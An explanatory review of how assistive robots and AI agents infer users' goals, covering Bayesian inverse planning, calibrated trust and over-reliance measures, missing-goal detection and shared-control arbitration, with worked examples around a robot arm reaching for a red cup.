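# How machines infer what people want, and how people come to rely on them too much

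## Goals, intentions, trust and reliance

Intent inference means estimating a person's goal or intention from what they do, say, look at or have done before. Robots that assist disabled people depend on it, as do many driver-assistance systems and AI agents, which are AI systems that take several steps toward a goal set by a user. Most research on intent inference comes from robotics and AI. An older body of research, which grew out of studies of pilots and plant operators, covers how far people trust automation, when they leave a task to it, and what happens when they do so too readily or not readily enough. Both areas of research apply when a machine acts on a guess about what someone wants, because the person then has to decide whether to accept the guess.

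### A robot arm and a red cup

Suppose a person with limited hand movement uses a wheelchair with a robot arm, and wants to pick up a red cup from a table that also holds a bowl and a telephone. They steer the arm with a joystick, which tilts along two axes. The gripper moves in six ways, three for position and three for angle, so the joystick can control only some of them at a time. *HARMONIC* (Newman, Aronson and colleagues, 2018) is a public collection of recordings from an eating task in which participants pressed a button to cycle between three joystick settings. The first moved a fork horizontally, the second raised, lowered and turned it, and the third tilted it.

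This switching adds to the user's physical and mental burden, according to *Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation* (2020). The burden is too great for some people. *Understanding Shared Control for Assistive Robotic Arms* (2023) cites three daily users of a commercial arm, the Kinova Jaco, who had given up using it for tasks as basic as eating and relied on caregivers instead.

Many prospective users do not want a fully autonomous arm, even though it would remove the joystick problem. In the home interviews and observations behind *Multiple Ways of Working with Users to Develop Physically Assistive Robots* (2024), participants wanted time alone without a caregiver, but they were wary of the failures of fully autonomous robots and wanted to stay in control of their aids at all times. Most could operate only one or two dimensions of control. The usual compromise is shared autonomy,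 in which the person and the machine control one task together and the machine adds to or adjusts the person's input.

The arm can help only if it has some idea which object the person wants. An early push to the left may fit the cup and the bowl equally well. The set of candidate objects may also change. In *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025) describe someone using an arm to shelve groceries while a roommate unloads more onto the table and moves things to make room. The user may also change their mind halfway through a reach. Most earlier systems assumed that somebody had supplied a list of possible goals in advance.

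### What there is to infer

The word "intention" is ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) opens with three uses: intending to do something later, acting with a further intention, and doing something intentionally. Engineers use the word even more loosely. In *Inferring Human Intent and Predicting Human Action in Human–Robot Collaboration* (2023), Hoffman, Bhattacharjee and Nikolaidis found "intention" and "goal" used for anything from a team's strategy to a choice of object to a preference. Van-Horenbeke and Peer note in *Activity, Plan, and Goal Recognition* (2021) that several authors advise against the term "intention recognition" for this reason.

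The developmental psychology paper *Understanding and sharing intentions* (Tomasello, Carpenter and colleagues, 2005) draws a workable distinction between a goal, which is the outcome a person is trying to bring about, and an intention, which is a plan the person has chosen and committed to in pursuit of that goal. The idea comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman (1987), who treats intentions as elements of partial plans. That the plans are partial matters for a robot, because someone may have decided to fetch a cup but not which side to approach it from.

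In the running case, the goal is to have the red cup in hand. A plan is a sequence of steps that would achieve the goal, such as going around the bowl and closing the gripper on the handle, and several plans may serve the same goal. The person's intention is the goal together with the plan they have committed to. A preference is a ranking of outcomes or of ways to reach them, such as gripping the handle rather than the rim or moving slowly rather than fast, and a person can hold one for years without acting on it.

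A goal can also be a means to a higher goal, as Tomasello and colleagues point out. The person may want the cup in order to drink, and an arm that has inferred only "cup" may not keep it level or bring it toward the mouth. The same paper describes a child approaching a closed box with new scissors. If someone else opens the box first, her reaction shows whether she only wanted it open (she is pleased) or wanted to open it herself (she is upset). The interviews about assistive arms suggest that some users also want to do things themselves, so an arm can deliver the right object quickly and still miss part of what they wanted.

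None of this is visible from outside, so a machine has to infer it from signals. The joystick command is the most direct, but it carries little information. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) points out that the control channels available to people with motor impairments are narrow, noisy and tiring to use. Gaze carries more information, since people tend to look at an object before they reach for it or name it. But their eyes also linger on obstacles, so a long look at the bowl may only mean that it is in the way. A request for "the cup" can be enough when there is one cup on the table, but it is ambiguous when there are two. Past behavior can then help, for example if the person drinks from the red cup every morning. Muscle activity can also indicate what the hand is attempting, posture can hint at the task, and pupil size tracks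 mental load.

Newman and colleagues recorded most of these signals at once while 24 people steered a fork toward one of three marshmallows, over 480 trials and about five hours of control. Such signals are fragile in practice. The muscle sensor often failed to start, and its data cover only about a fifth of the runs.

Machines infer what people want partly because asking them has drawbacks. Some systems let the user pick an object from a screen, but each selection is one more input from someone who finds giving input slow and tiring, and the screen has to show the right object in the first place. People who can speak and type freely also leave things out, such as that the cup they asked for should stay upright. Inference can also let a machine act sooner. Hoffman and colleagues give the example of a welding robot that could wait for a command, or wait until a worker has placed the parts,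 but would be a better partner if it could anticipate where the next part was going. Someone still has to catch the wrong guesses, though. Hoffman and colleagues note that the processes behind human behaviour are too complex for existing models, so any inference rests on oversimplification and will succeed only part of the time.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

Whether people catch a machine's mistakes depends partly on trust. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that later work takes as a starting point, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the act of accepting a machine's output or leaving a task to it. If a user is steering a robot arm with a joystick and the arm starts to move toward a cup, trust is the user's expectation that it will get there, and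 reliance is letting go of the joystick.

Lee and See describe trust as an attitude shaped by beliefs about the machine. Trust shapes the intention to rely on the machine, which leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Other factors also affect whether people intend to rely on a machine and whether they do so. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it, or setting it up may take more effort than it saves. People can also come to rely on a machine they doubt because their workload is heavy or they have no alternative, as when no caregiver is in the house.

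People's reliance on a machine also depends on their confidence in themselves. In one experiment that Lee and See review, errors by a car navigation aid reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found a similar pattern, measuring reliance as the similarity, from 0 to 1, between the AI's advice and a participant's final plan. When participants had requested advice, 53% of plans were more than 80% similar to it, compared with 5% when they had declined it. Similarity rose with confidence in the AI and fell with self-confidence. These associations were small (coefficients of 0.02 and −0.03) and do not establish causation, but they fit the older finding that two people who trust a machine equally may rely on it to different degrees.

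The terms for inappropriate reliance on automation come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who call over-reliance "misuse" and neglect or underuse "disuse". Misuse in this sense implies no bad intent. As an example, Lee and See cite the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who failed to intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. According to Parasuraman and Riley, frequent false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and they often occur because designers ignored how rare the dangerous condition was. Parasuraman and Riley also use the term "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a function without regard to how it affects the people who work with it. A good deal of misuse and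 disuse therefore results from decisions that designers and managers make before the operator uses the system.

Lee and See argue for designing toward appropriate reliance rather than more trust. Appropriate reliance requires trust to match what the machine can do, which they call calibration. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the machine's capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. A user's trust can also be about right on average but wrong in particular situations, which Lee and See would call a lack of specificity. If the arm finds cups reliably on a clear table and badly on a cluttered one, a user with one fixed level of trust will be too cautious when the table is clear and too relaxed when it is cluttered.

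People need information to calibrate their trust. Lee and See sort this information into performance (what the automation does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Information about process is hard to supply when a robot arm infers goals, because the user sees the gripper move but not which goal the arm has guessed.

### Counting over-reliance and under-reliance

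*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on AI advice, argues that asking people how much they trust a machine does not show whether they rely on it at the right times. Measuring appropriate reliance means comparing when the machine's advice was correct with when the person accepted it.

In a hypothetical set of 50 reaches, a robot arm selects the object the user wants 40 times and the wrong one 10 times. Each time, the arm starts moving toward the object it selected, and the user either lets it continue or pushes the joystick to oppose the movement.

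| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine right** | Appropriate reliance: 36 | Under-reliance: 4 |
| **Machine wrong** | Over-reliance: 4 | Appropriate rejection: 6 |

The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong outputs that the person accepted, 4 out of 10, or 40%. The under-reliance rate is the share of right outputs that the person rejected, 4 out of 40, or 10%. The user made four mistakes of each kind, but the rates differ because the arm was right more often than it was wrong. Over-reliance is harder to see in cruder figures. The user accepted 40 of the 50 guesses, which matches the arm's accuracy and looks like perfect calibration, even though 4 of its 10 errors got through. They made the right call 42 times out of 50, two more than if they had accepted every guess.

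The table leaves out something that matters when the machine gives advice. A person who ends up agreeing with it may have followed it, or may have thought the same all along. Many experimenters therefore record a first answer, show the advice, and then take a final answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists the four outcomes that count when the first answer and the advice differ and one of them is right: the person rightly keeps their answer, wrongly abandons it, rightly switches, or wrongly refuses to switch. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the two ratios that follow from these:

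- Relative AI reliance = right switches ÷ (right switches + wrong refusals)
- Relative self-reliance = answers rightly kept ÷ (answers rightly kept + answers wrongly abandoned)

If the machine is right in 20 such disagreements and the person switches to its answer in 15 of them, relative AI reliance is 75%. If the person is right in another 10 and keeps their own answer in 6, relative self-reliance is 60%.

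Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used the simpler table and ten used these ratios. Twenty collected a separate first answer, and twenty recruited novices. Shared autonomy has no separate first answer, because the joystick and the motors move the gripper together and each command depends on what the arm has just done. The experiments' findings about reliance on advice therefore apply to intent inference only by an analogy that needs testing.

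The arm task has a right answer, since the user knows which object they wanted and an experimenter can ask. Many uses of AI don't. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer. Without one, nobody can fill in the rows of the table. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) adds two difficulties specific to language models. First, a reply may be partly right, and a user may use one paragraph and discard the next. Second, influence builds up over many turns, so there is no single moment of acceptance to count. Text similarity avoids the second problem by measuring how much of the AI's text a person used, but it doesn't show whether they should have used it.

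Ibrahim and colleagues propose defining over-reliance by outcomes instead, as relying on the model and failing to achieve what one wanted. This definition can handle open-ended tasks, but it makes the judgment depend partly on luck. A user who followed sound career advice and was still laid off would count as having over-relied. Outcomes may also take weeks to appear.

### The loop

Each reach can be scored as right or wrong, but it also changes the next one. People learn about a machine mainly by relying on it, and Lee and See point out that this is especially true of automation that carries out actions. For example, a user who overrides the arm at every reach never finds out that it was heading for the cup. Similarly, an operator who has switched to manual control cannot see whether the automatic controller has improved, which may be one reason trust does not fully recover after a fault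 is gone.

The arm learns from the user, but what it observes is ambiguous. A push against its motion may mean that it chose the wrong object, or that the user wanted to do this task alone. A still joystick may mean agreement, fatigue or a lapse of attention. People also change how they behave once they have worked with a robot for a while, and Hoffman and colleagues observe that this quickly makes any inference about them outdated. The machine infers a goal and acts on it, the person accepts the action, corrects it or gives up, and the machine uses that response as evidence for its next inference.

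## Inferring a goal from a person's actions

Planning starts from a goal and works out which actions would achieve it. Most methods of goal inference do the reverse. The machine takes a list of goals the person might have, works out how likely someone with each goal would be to do what this person has just done, and gives more weight to the goals that make the action likely. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) compares the problem with vision. Many goals could produce the same push on a joystick, just as many scenes could produce the same image, so the observer needs prior knowledge as well as the evidence.

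### The update, step by step

The machine revises its belief with Bayes' rule:

P(g | u) ∝ P(u | g) P(g)

Here g is a goal on the list and u is the action the machine observed, such as a push on the joystick. P(g), the prior, is the probability of the goal before the action. P(u | g), the likelihood, is the probability that a person with goal g would take action u. P(g | u), the posterior, is the revised probability of the goal. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The machine computes the right-hand side for every goal and divides each result by the total, so the probabilities add up to 1. The posterior then becomes the prior for the next action.

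The likelihood requires a model of how people act. The usual choice is the Boltzmann-rational model, which describes someone who usually, but not always, picks the better action for their goal:

P(u | g) ∝ exp(β Q_g(u))

Q_g(u) is the value of taking action u when the goal is g. It is usually negative because it includes the cost of the action and of the best route from there to the goal. The function exp is the exponential, and β (beta) is a number, zero or larger, that sets how reliably the person picks the better action. This time the total is over the actions open to the person, so their probabilities add up to 1 for each goal.

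Suppose the table in front of the robot arm holds only the red cup, on the left, and the bowl, on the right, and the machine starts with a probability of 0.5 that the person wants each one. A push toward the object the person wants is worth −1, and a push away from it is worth −3, since they would have to come back. With β at 1, someone who wants the cup pushes left with probability exp(−1) / (exp(−1) + exp(−3)), or 0.88, and someone who wants the bowl pushes left with probability 0.12. One left push therefore raises the probability that the person wants the cup to 0.88, and a second raises it to 0.98.

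Each left push multiplies the odds of cup against bowl by exp(2β), where 2 is the difference between the two values. This factor is 7.4 when β is 1 but only 1.6 when β is 0.25. At the lower β, two left pushes raise the probability of the cup to only 0.73.

The prior can account for habits. If the person drinks from the red cup every morning, the machine might start with a 0.8 probability that they want the cup. With β at 1, one push to the right would lower that probability to 0.35, compared with 0.12 if the machine had started at 0.5.

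### What beta does and how to set it

If β is 0, the model describes someone who pushes at random, so no number of pushes will change the belief about their goal. If β is very high, the model describes someone who never errs, so one slip of the hand almost rules out their real goal. Baker and colleagues note that, for whole paths, a high β closely fits people who take the shortest route but fits erratic people very badly, while a low β fits most paths moderately and none closely.

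The size of β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the Q values. Multiplying every Q in the example by ten and dividing β by ten would leave all the beliefs the same.

Researchers can set β by collecting trials in which they know the true goal and choosing the value that best predicts those goals. A common score is log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the machine gave to the true goal, so lower is better. After two left pushes, a β of 1 scores 0.02 if the person wanted the cup and 4.02 if they wanted the bowl. A β of 0.25 scores 0.31 and 1.31. The lower β therefore suits a user who wants the other object more than about one time in ten after two pushes in the same direction.

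Jain and Argall (2018), in *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*, used data from a pilot experiment to fit β this way for an assistive arm and got 0.045. This value is not comparable with those in the example, because their Q measures how well the user's command agrees with the one an automatic controller would give for the same goal. They expected users' commands to be imperfect because of factors such as awkward interfaces, physical or cognitive impairments, obstacles and distraction. These factors differ from person to person, which is an argument for fitting β to each user.

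In the dissertation *Mathematical Models for Human-Robot Systems in Assistive Robotics*, Jain (2019) compared each user's own β with the values fitted to other participants and reported a benefit from the individual values. Some participants had motor impairments. They steered with a joystick or a sip-and-puff device, which the user operates by breathing in and out through a tube.

However, a fitted β depends on more than the person. The update treats each observation as independent evidence, but a joystick held to the left for one second may produce 20 nearly identical readings. If the machine counted them as 20 separate pushes, even a β of 0.25 would raise the cup's probability above 0.9999. A β fitted to such data will tend to be low to compensate. Jain and Argall also averaged the readings over two seconds, mainly to smooth out corrections and noise. The fit also assumes that people push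 as they would without help, which may stop being true once they are used to the machine's guesses.

### From single pushes to whole paths

A machine can also apply the same model to the whole path so far. This version comes from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches someone perform a task and works out what costs or rewards would explain their behaviour. Many different costs usually fit the same demonstrations. Ziebart and colleagues (2008) dealt with this in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Their method chooses the probability distribution over paths that matches the demonstrations on average while assuming as little else as possible. The probability of a path then falls exponentially with its cost, which is the Boltzmann-rational model applied to whole paths instead of single actions.

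Partway through a reach, the machine can calculate how much of a detour the person would have made for each possible goal. It adds the distance travelled so far to the shortest remaining distance to the goal, then subtracts the shortest distance from the start. Suppose the cup and the bowl each start 50 cm from the gripper. After 20 cm of travel the cup is 32 cm away and the bowl 42 cm away, so the detour is 2 cm for the cup and 12 cm for the bowl. With a β of 0.2 per centimetre, this 10 cm difference gives odds of exp(0.2 × 10) in favour of the cup, which is again a probability of 0.88. This is an approximation because it compares only the shortest paths, while the exact calculation would sum over every path the arm could take.

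Researchers in plan recognition took a different approach and arrived at a similar comparison. *Intention Recognition With ProbLog* defines plan recognition as inferring both a person's goal and the sequence of actions they will use to reach it. Early systems matched observed actions against a library of plans that someone had to write. Ramírez and Geffner (2009) replaced the library with an ordinary planning program, which generates plans for each candidate goal as needed. Their 2010 probabilistic version compares, for each goal, a plan that fits the observed actions with one that does not. The less efficient the fitting plan is by comparison, the less probable the goal.

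### Allowing for a change of mind

Both the push-by-push update and the path version can be slow to recover when the person switches goals, because old evidence counts as much as new. Jain and Argall therefore had the machine move a little probability from every goal to the others before each update, in case the person had changed their mind since the last observation. They set the chance of a change to 0.1 per step. The table shows how this affects the probability of the cup after each sequence of pushes in the cup-and-bowl example.

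| Pushes so far | β = 1 | β = 0.25 | β = 1, with a 0.1 chance of a change at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Left, left | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| Left, left, right | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Left, left, right, right | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.11 |

After two pushes each way, a machine that assumes the person never changes their mind returns to its starting estimate. One that allows for changes of mind gives the bowl a probability of 0.89, but a single accidental push to the right also distorts its estimate more.

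People seem to allow for changes of mind when they judge each other's goals. Baker and colleagues showed 16 people short animations of a dot, described as an alien, heading for one of three marked destinations in a simple maze. Each of the 99 animations stopped partway, and participants rated how likely each destination was. The researchers compared these ratings with four models. One assumed a single fixed goal, another allowed the goal to change, a third allowed a stop along the way, and the last picked whatever the dot had last moved toward. The model with changing goals matched the participants' ratings best, with a β of 2 and a 0.25 chance of the goal changing after each action.

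The ratings also showed that people considered routes the dot had not taken. In some mazes, a wall stood between the start and destination B. When the wall was solid, people thought A and B were about equally likely while the dot went around it. When the wall had a gap, they rated B less likely early on, because a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap. A rule based only on the dot's last movement would miss this difference. The result is good evidence that inverse planning describes how people interpret simple movements. But the researchers designed the dot's paths, so the experiment does not show that people who steer a robot arm behave as the Boltzmann-rational model assumes.

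Jain and Argall tested that more directly, with 12 able-bodied novices. The participants first watched a robot arm replay 30 movements steered by an expert. For each movement, they named the object they thought the arm was heading for or said they were not sure. Even this was hard for them, and the full version of the algorithm, which combined the user's commands with the gripper's distance from each object, was right more often. The participants made fewer wrong guesses than right ones and were more willing to admit uncertainty. Jain and Argall consider that willingness valuable in an assistant because help toward the wrong goal can be worse than no help.

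The same people then steered the arm themselves in four tasks, and sometimes switched goals halfway. A method based only on which object was nearest usually reached a confident prediction too late to be useful. The path-based method was quick, but after a switch it often gave high probabilities to the wrong goal. Jain and Argall's full version had significantly lower log-loss than the path-based method in those trials. People also finished faster with its assistance than with no help or with a simpler version that used distance alone. However, they did the unassisted trials first and the trials with the full version last, so practice may explain part of the gain.

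### People who plan imperfectly

The Boltzmann-rational model assumes that people know the best route and sometimes fail to take it, but many real mistakes come from a flawed plan. Someone may steer the gripper all the way to the cup before noticing that the bowl blocks the handle, and then have to back out. Each movement made sense given what they had thought of so far.

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) builds this limitation into its model of the person. The simulated person searches for a plan up to a limited budget, carries out the partial plan, and plans again when that plan runs out or something unexpected happens. The budget varies at random, with very short and very long searches both unlikely. The search is also noisy, so the person may pursue a route that only looks promising.

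To infer a goal exactly under this model, a machine would have to consider every partial plan the person might have made. The algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search, uses a particle filter instead. A particle is one concrete guess, made up of a goal and a partial plan for reaching it, and each particle carries a weight. The steps are as follows:

1. The algorithm draws a set of particles from the prior over goals.
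2. When a new observation arrives, it extends the plan of any particle whose plan has run out or no longer fits the situation.
3. It lowers the weight of particles whose plans predicted something else.
4. When a few particles hold most of the weight, it drops weak ones and copies strong ones.
5. It can also propose goals it had dropped, or new plans from the point where an old one went wrong.

The machine sets the probability that the cup is the goal equal to the "cup" particles' share of the total weight. The method saves computation because it doesn't have to plan fully for every goal in advance, and it only needs to extend a few of the plans at any moment.

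Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested goal inference in a maze of locked doors, where each key opens one door and the goal is one of three gems. In one case, the agent sets off for the blue gem, realizes it needs another key and turns back. In another, it wastes a key and can no longer reach the gem. Older plan-recognition methods cannot account for the second case because they assume that the goal is achievable.

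Eight people judged the agent's goal at intervals along ten such paths, six of them flawed. Their judgments had a correlation of 0.89 with the new algorithm's and 0.51 with those of a Boltzmann-rational model. On the path where the agent turned back, the Boltzmann-rational model continued to favour the yellow gem because it treats undoing a step as a random error. Both the people and the new algorithm inferred that the agent wanted something else. The researchers describe this small study as a pilot.

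The algorithm was also reasonably accurate. Three quarters of the way along a path in the gem maze, it ranked the true goal first 74% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. A Boltzmann-rational method reached 80%, but it had an unfair advantage because it had access to the paths beforehand. The researchers generated the flawed paths with the same kind of planner that the algorithm assumes, which helps the algorithm, but it still reached 79% on paths from five human volunteers.

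### Goals made of smaller tasks

Picking up a cup may be one step in making breakfast. A machine that treats every combination of steps as a separate goal ends up with a very long list of goals, many of which begin with the same steps. *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Ip and colleagues, 2026) organizes goals as a hierarchy, in which "make soup", for instance, breaks down into picking up an onion, chopping it and cooking.

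The method assumes that the person chooses how to break the task into smaller ones, then chooses an order for the steps. They may have completed any number of those steps when the machine observes them. To score a goal, the machine compares the most probable plan that includes the observed actions with the most probable plan overall. A goal scores well if the person's actions are close to what someone with that goal would have done.

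An earlier recognizer by Höller and colleagues (2018) used the same kind of hierarchy but could only accept or reject a goal. If a cook picked up an onion, chopped it and then reached for a plate, and the soup recipe had no step involving a plate, that recognizer would reject soup as the goal. In the probabilistic version, reaching for the plate only makes soup less likely. In practice, this requires a planning program that can insert stray actions into a plan, and existing programs do so only under restrictions.

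Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated kitchen with over 1,000 possible meals. After 40% of the actions, its first choice was right 44% of the time, compared with 33% for the older recognizer. After 80% of the actions, the older recognizer was right more often, 92% of the time compared with 80%, though the new method's top three choices almost always included the true meal. The early advantage may matter more for an assistant, since help is most useful before the person has done the work. But 44% accuracy is still too low for a machine to start cooking based on its first guess.

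### When the true goal is not on the list

Dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1 even if every goal on the list is wrong. Suppose the person wants a telephone that stands behind the cup and the bowl, but the machine's list contains only the cup and the bowl. The person pushes forward, which is a poor choice for either listed object, worth −4 for the cup and −5 for the bowl. Left and right pushes keep their earlier values. With β at 1, someone who wanted the cup would push forward about 4% of the time, and someone who wanted the bowl about 1.6%. Five forward pushes then have a probability of roughly one in 8 million for the cup and one in a billion for the bowl. Neither explanation is believable, but the update keeps only the ratio between them and gives the cup a probability of 0.99.

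More evidence does not help, because each further push makes the machine more confident that the person wants the cup. Nor can anyone detect the problem from the machine's confidence alone, because it can be 0.99 whether the cup explains the person's movements well or explains them badly but better than the bowl does.

People are better than machines at inferring goals they didn't expect. *Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition* describes work by Bonchek-Dokow and Kaminka in which participants watched something move straight toward a place they might not have considered as a goal. The participants inferred the new goal as they watched, giving more weight to the directness of the movement than to their earlier beliefs about which goals were possible.

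A user study by Belsare and colleagues shows how this failure affects the person at the joystick. Eighteen people used a robot arm to grasp an object that stood behind two others. In one condition, the assistance system's list of possible goals included only the two objects in front. The system calculated its confidence from each object's distance to the gripper and how well it matched the user's command, rather than by Bayes' rule, but it too could choose only among listed objects. The target stood close to both front objects, and the system always assigned high confidence to one of them.

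This form of help was significantly worse than none, and nobody preferred it. Users rated the robot's speed at 2.1 on a 7-point scale, compared with 4.6 when they steered without help. They rated their frustration at 5.3 with help and 1.6 without it, and their trust at 2.1 with help and 4.3 without it. The robot kept switching between the two wrong objects while one user tried to push past them. That user thought the task was impossible and said the robot was "stuck in an infinite loop". People could finish only because the researchers had capped the robot's share of control at 80%.

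Belsare and colleagues designed the task to be easy to do by hand and hard for an assistant with an incomplete list, so the size of the gap is little evidence of what would happen in everyday use. Still, a household robot will often come across objects that nobody has told it about.

The researchers' own system, Vision-Only Shared Autonomy, builds its list of possible goals using a camera on the robot's arm. An object detector counts the objects in view, a second program groups the points in the depth image into that many clusters, and the centre of each cluster becomes a possible goal. In the task with the hidden target, the system was significantly faster and took less effort than the assistance with the incomplete list. In a simpler task where the other system had a perfect list, it came within about 10% of that system's time. It depends on the detector counting correctly, and the researchers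 still had to supply the places where objects could go. It may also add an object such as the telephone to the list, but not a purpose such as pouring the water into the sink.

Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, address the problem by checking whether any listed goal fits at all. They estimate β afresh for each goal, from the current movement, and use it as a measure of fit. Their estimate is

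β_g = t k / (2 (λ + D_g))

where t is the number of time steps so far, k is the number of dimensions in which the user can act, λ is a constant that keeps the estimate from growing without limit, and D_g is the detour the person would have made if g were their goal. A small detour for the time elapsed gives a high β, which means the goal explains the movement well. If β is low for every goal, the machine concludes that the true one is missing and leaves the person in control.

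The telephone example shows why this works. Forward is the worst of the three pushes for both the cup and the bowl, so the β that best explains five forward pushes is 0 for either goal, meaning that a person who wanted one of those objects would have to be pushing at random. Zurek and colleagues found the same pattern when they moved a simulated arm along an ideal path to an unlisted goal. The belief in one listed goal quickly rose to 1, but the estimated β stayed low for every listed goal.

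They then tested the method with 11 users, who steered the simulated arm from a keyboard. When the goal was on the list, the method did about as well as standard assistance and better than no assistance. When users had to reach an unlisted location or perform an unlisted skill, pouring from a cup, they made significantly smaller errors and pressed fewer keys than with standard assistance. Their results were about the same as with no assistance, as expected when the machine leaves control to the user. Standard assistance produced smoother movements in the pouring task, but apparently because it forced people to the wrong place and kept them from pouring.

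Users could also teach the machine the missing goal. After five demonstrations, the machine learned a cost function for it by inverse reinforcement learning and added it to the list. In the pouring task, users then needed significantly less effort than without help.

This remedy can fail the people these arms are meant for, because a low β can mean either that the goal is missing or that the user has a tremor, a poor interface or a bad day. Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that a very erratic user with a familiar goal might seem to be doing something new, and the machine would then withdraw its help from someone who needs it. Fitting β to each user in advance, as Jain did, could give the machine a baseline for that person, but neither study tested the combination. Detection can also come late. If the telephone is directly behind the cup, reaching for the telephone looks the same as reaching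 for the cup until the gripper has passed the cup.

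## Deciding how to help when the goal is uncertain

A machine that has estimated how likely each goal is must still choose what to do. In the cup-and-bowl example, after one push to the left, the probability is 0.88 that the person wants the cup and 0.12 that they want the bowl. The arm could head for the cup, wait for another push, move somewhere that suits both objects, or ask.

### Predict, then act

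In the simplest approach, predict-then-act, the machine waits until the probability of one goal passes a threshold, then helps with that goal as though it were certain. Some current systems still work this way, including the one in *Environment Design for Reliable Shared Autonomy with Probabilistic Guarantees* (2026). The paper's new idea is to arrange the objects on the table so that the machine can tell the goals apart sooner.

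A lower threshold lets the arm help sooner, but the arm goes to the wrong object more often. With β at 1, the arm helps after one left push if the threshold is 0.8, but waits for a second push if it is 0.95. If the threshold is high, the person may have done most of the reaching before the arm helps. The delay tends to be longest when the objects are close together, because a movement toward one is then also a movement toward the others.

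### Averaging two commands

Once the machine starts to help, it has to combine its own command with the person's. The usual method is linear blending:

applied action = γ × user input + (1 − γ) × machine action

Here γ (gamma) is the person's share of control, ranging from 0, where the machine has full control, to 1, where the machine contributes nothing. Setting γ is a form of arbitration, the rule for how much the person and the machine each contribute to the final action.

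Many systems lower γ as the machine becomes more confident about the goal. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures confidence as the difference between the probabilities of the two most likely goals, which would be 0.76 after that first left push. *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) concludes from a user study that arbitration should also depend on how much the robot can rely on its own abilities and the user's, and even on who the user is.

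Blending can fail even when the machine has the right goal. Suppose the bowl stands directly between the gripper and the cup. The person steers 30 degrees left to go around it, and the machine has planned a route 30 degrees to the right. Following either command alone would get the gripper to the cup. With γ at 0.5, the sideways parts cancel and the gripper moves straight into the bowl at 87% of its normal speed. Greater confidence about the goal does not prevent this, because as confidence rises, γ falls from near 1 toward 0 and passes through the middle values that cause the collision.

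*Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (Trautman, 2016) traces the problem to a hidden assumption in the average, that the person and the machine each have only one possible future. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (Trautman, 2015) derives linear blending from a fuller probabilistic model and finds that it follows only if the predictions for the person and the machine each have a single peak. That condition fails when there are two ways around a bowl, because each way adds a peak.

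Adding a safeguard that ignores any command that looks unsafe can also fail, as an example from Trautman shows. A robot is in a hallway where a crowd is waiting for an elevator, with a service elevator beyond them. Its operator hears the crowd's elevator coming, realizes that the crowd is about to clear, and steers straight ahead. The safeguard overrides the operator, the robot swerves to the edge of the hallway, and the boarding crowd traps it there. Trautman's alternative keeps several possible routes for each party and picks the most probable combination of the person's route, the machine's route and the movements of everything around them. In the bowl example, a push to the left would make the machine's left-hand route the better match, even if the machine had first preferred the right. These cases are thought experiments, so they show that averaging can fail but not how often it does.

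Chen and colleagues tested confidence-based blending with 12 people, nine of whom had a background in robotics. Participants steered a robot arm to grasp one of three pieces of stationery. Depending on the trial, they kept to one object, switched once on a signal, or went back and forth between objects. They finished faster with blending than when steering alone. However, blending did not make their commands agree more closely with the robot's, and in the back-and-forth trials the two disagreed more than they did without assistance. The researchers suggest that the help confused people further because nothing showed them which object the robot had inferred they wanted.

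Their own system kept the blending and added a physical cue. When confidence was low, the arm resisted the user's movements, but it resisted least in the direction that matched its guess. When confidence was high, it pulled in that direction. Ten of the 12 participants preferred this version.

### Choosing one action for all the goals

Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2018) skip the prediction step in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*. They treat the person's goal as a hidden part of the state of the world and have the machine choose the action with the lowest expected cost over all the goals. This kind of problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a series of decisions in which the decision-maker cannot see everything that matters.

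An exact solution would have to consider every action the machine might take, every response the person might make, how each response would change the belief, what the machine should do then, and so on until the end of the task. That is far too much computation for an arm that has to keep moving. Hindsight optimization simplifies the problem by assuming that the machine will find out the goal immediately after its next action. The machine can then work out the cost for each goal separately, and it chooses the action a that minimizes

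Σ_g P(g) C_g(a)

P(g) is the current probability of goal g, and C_g(a) is the cost of taking action a now and then following the best route to g. The sum runs over every goal on the list. The machine repeats the calculation at each step with the latest probabilities, so it can correct its course when the person's next push changes them.

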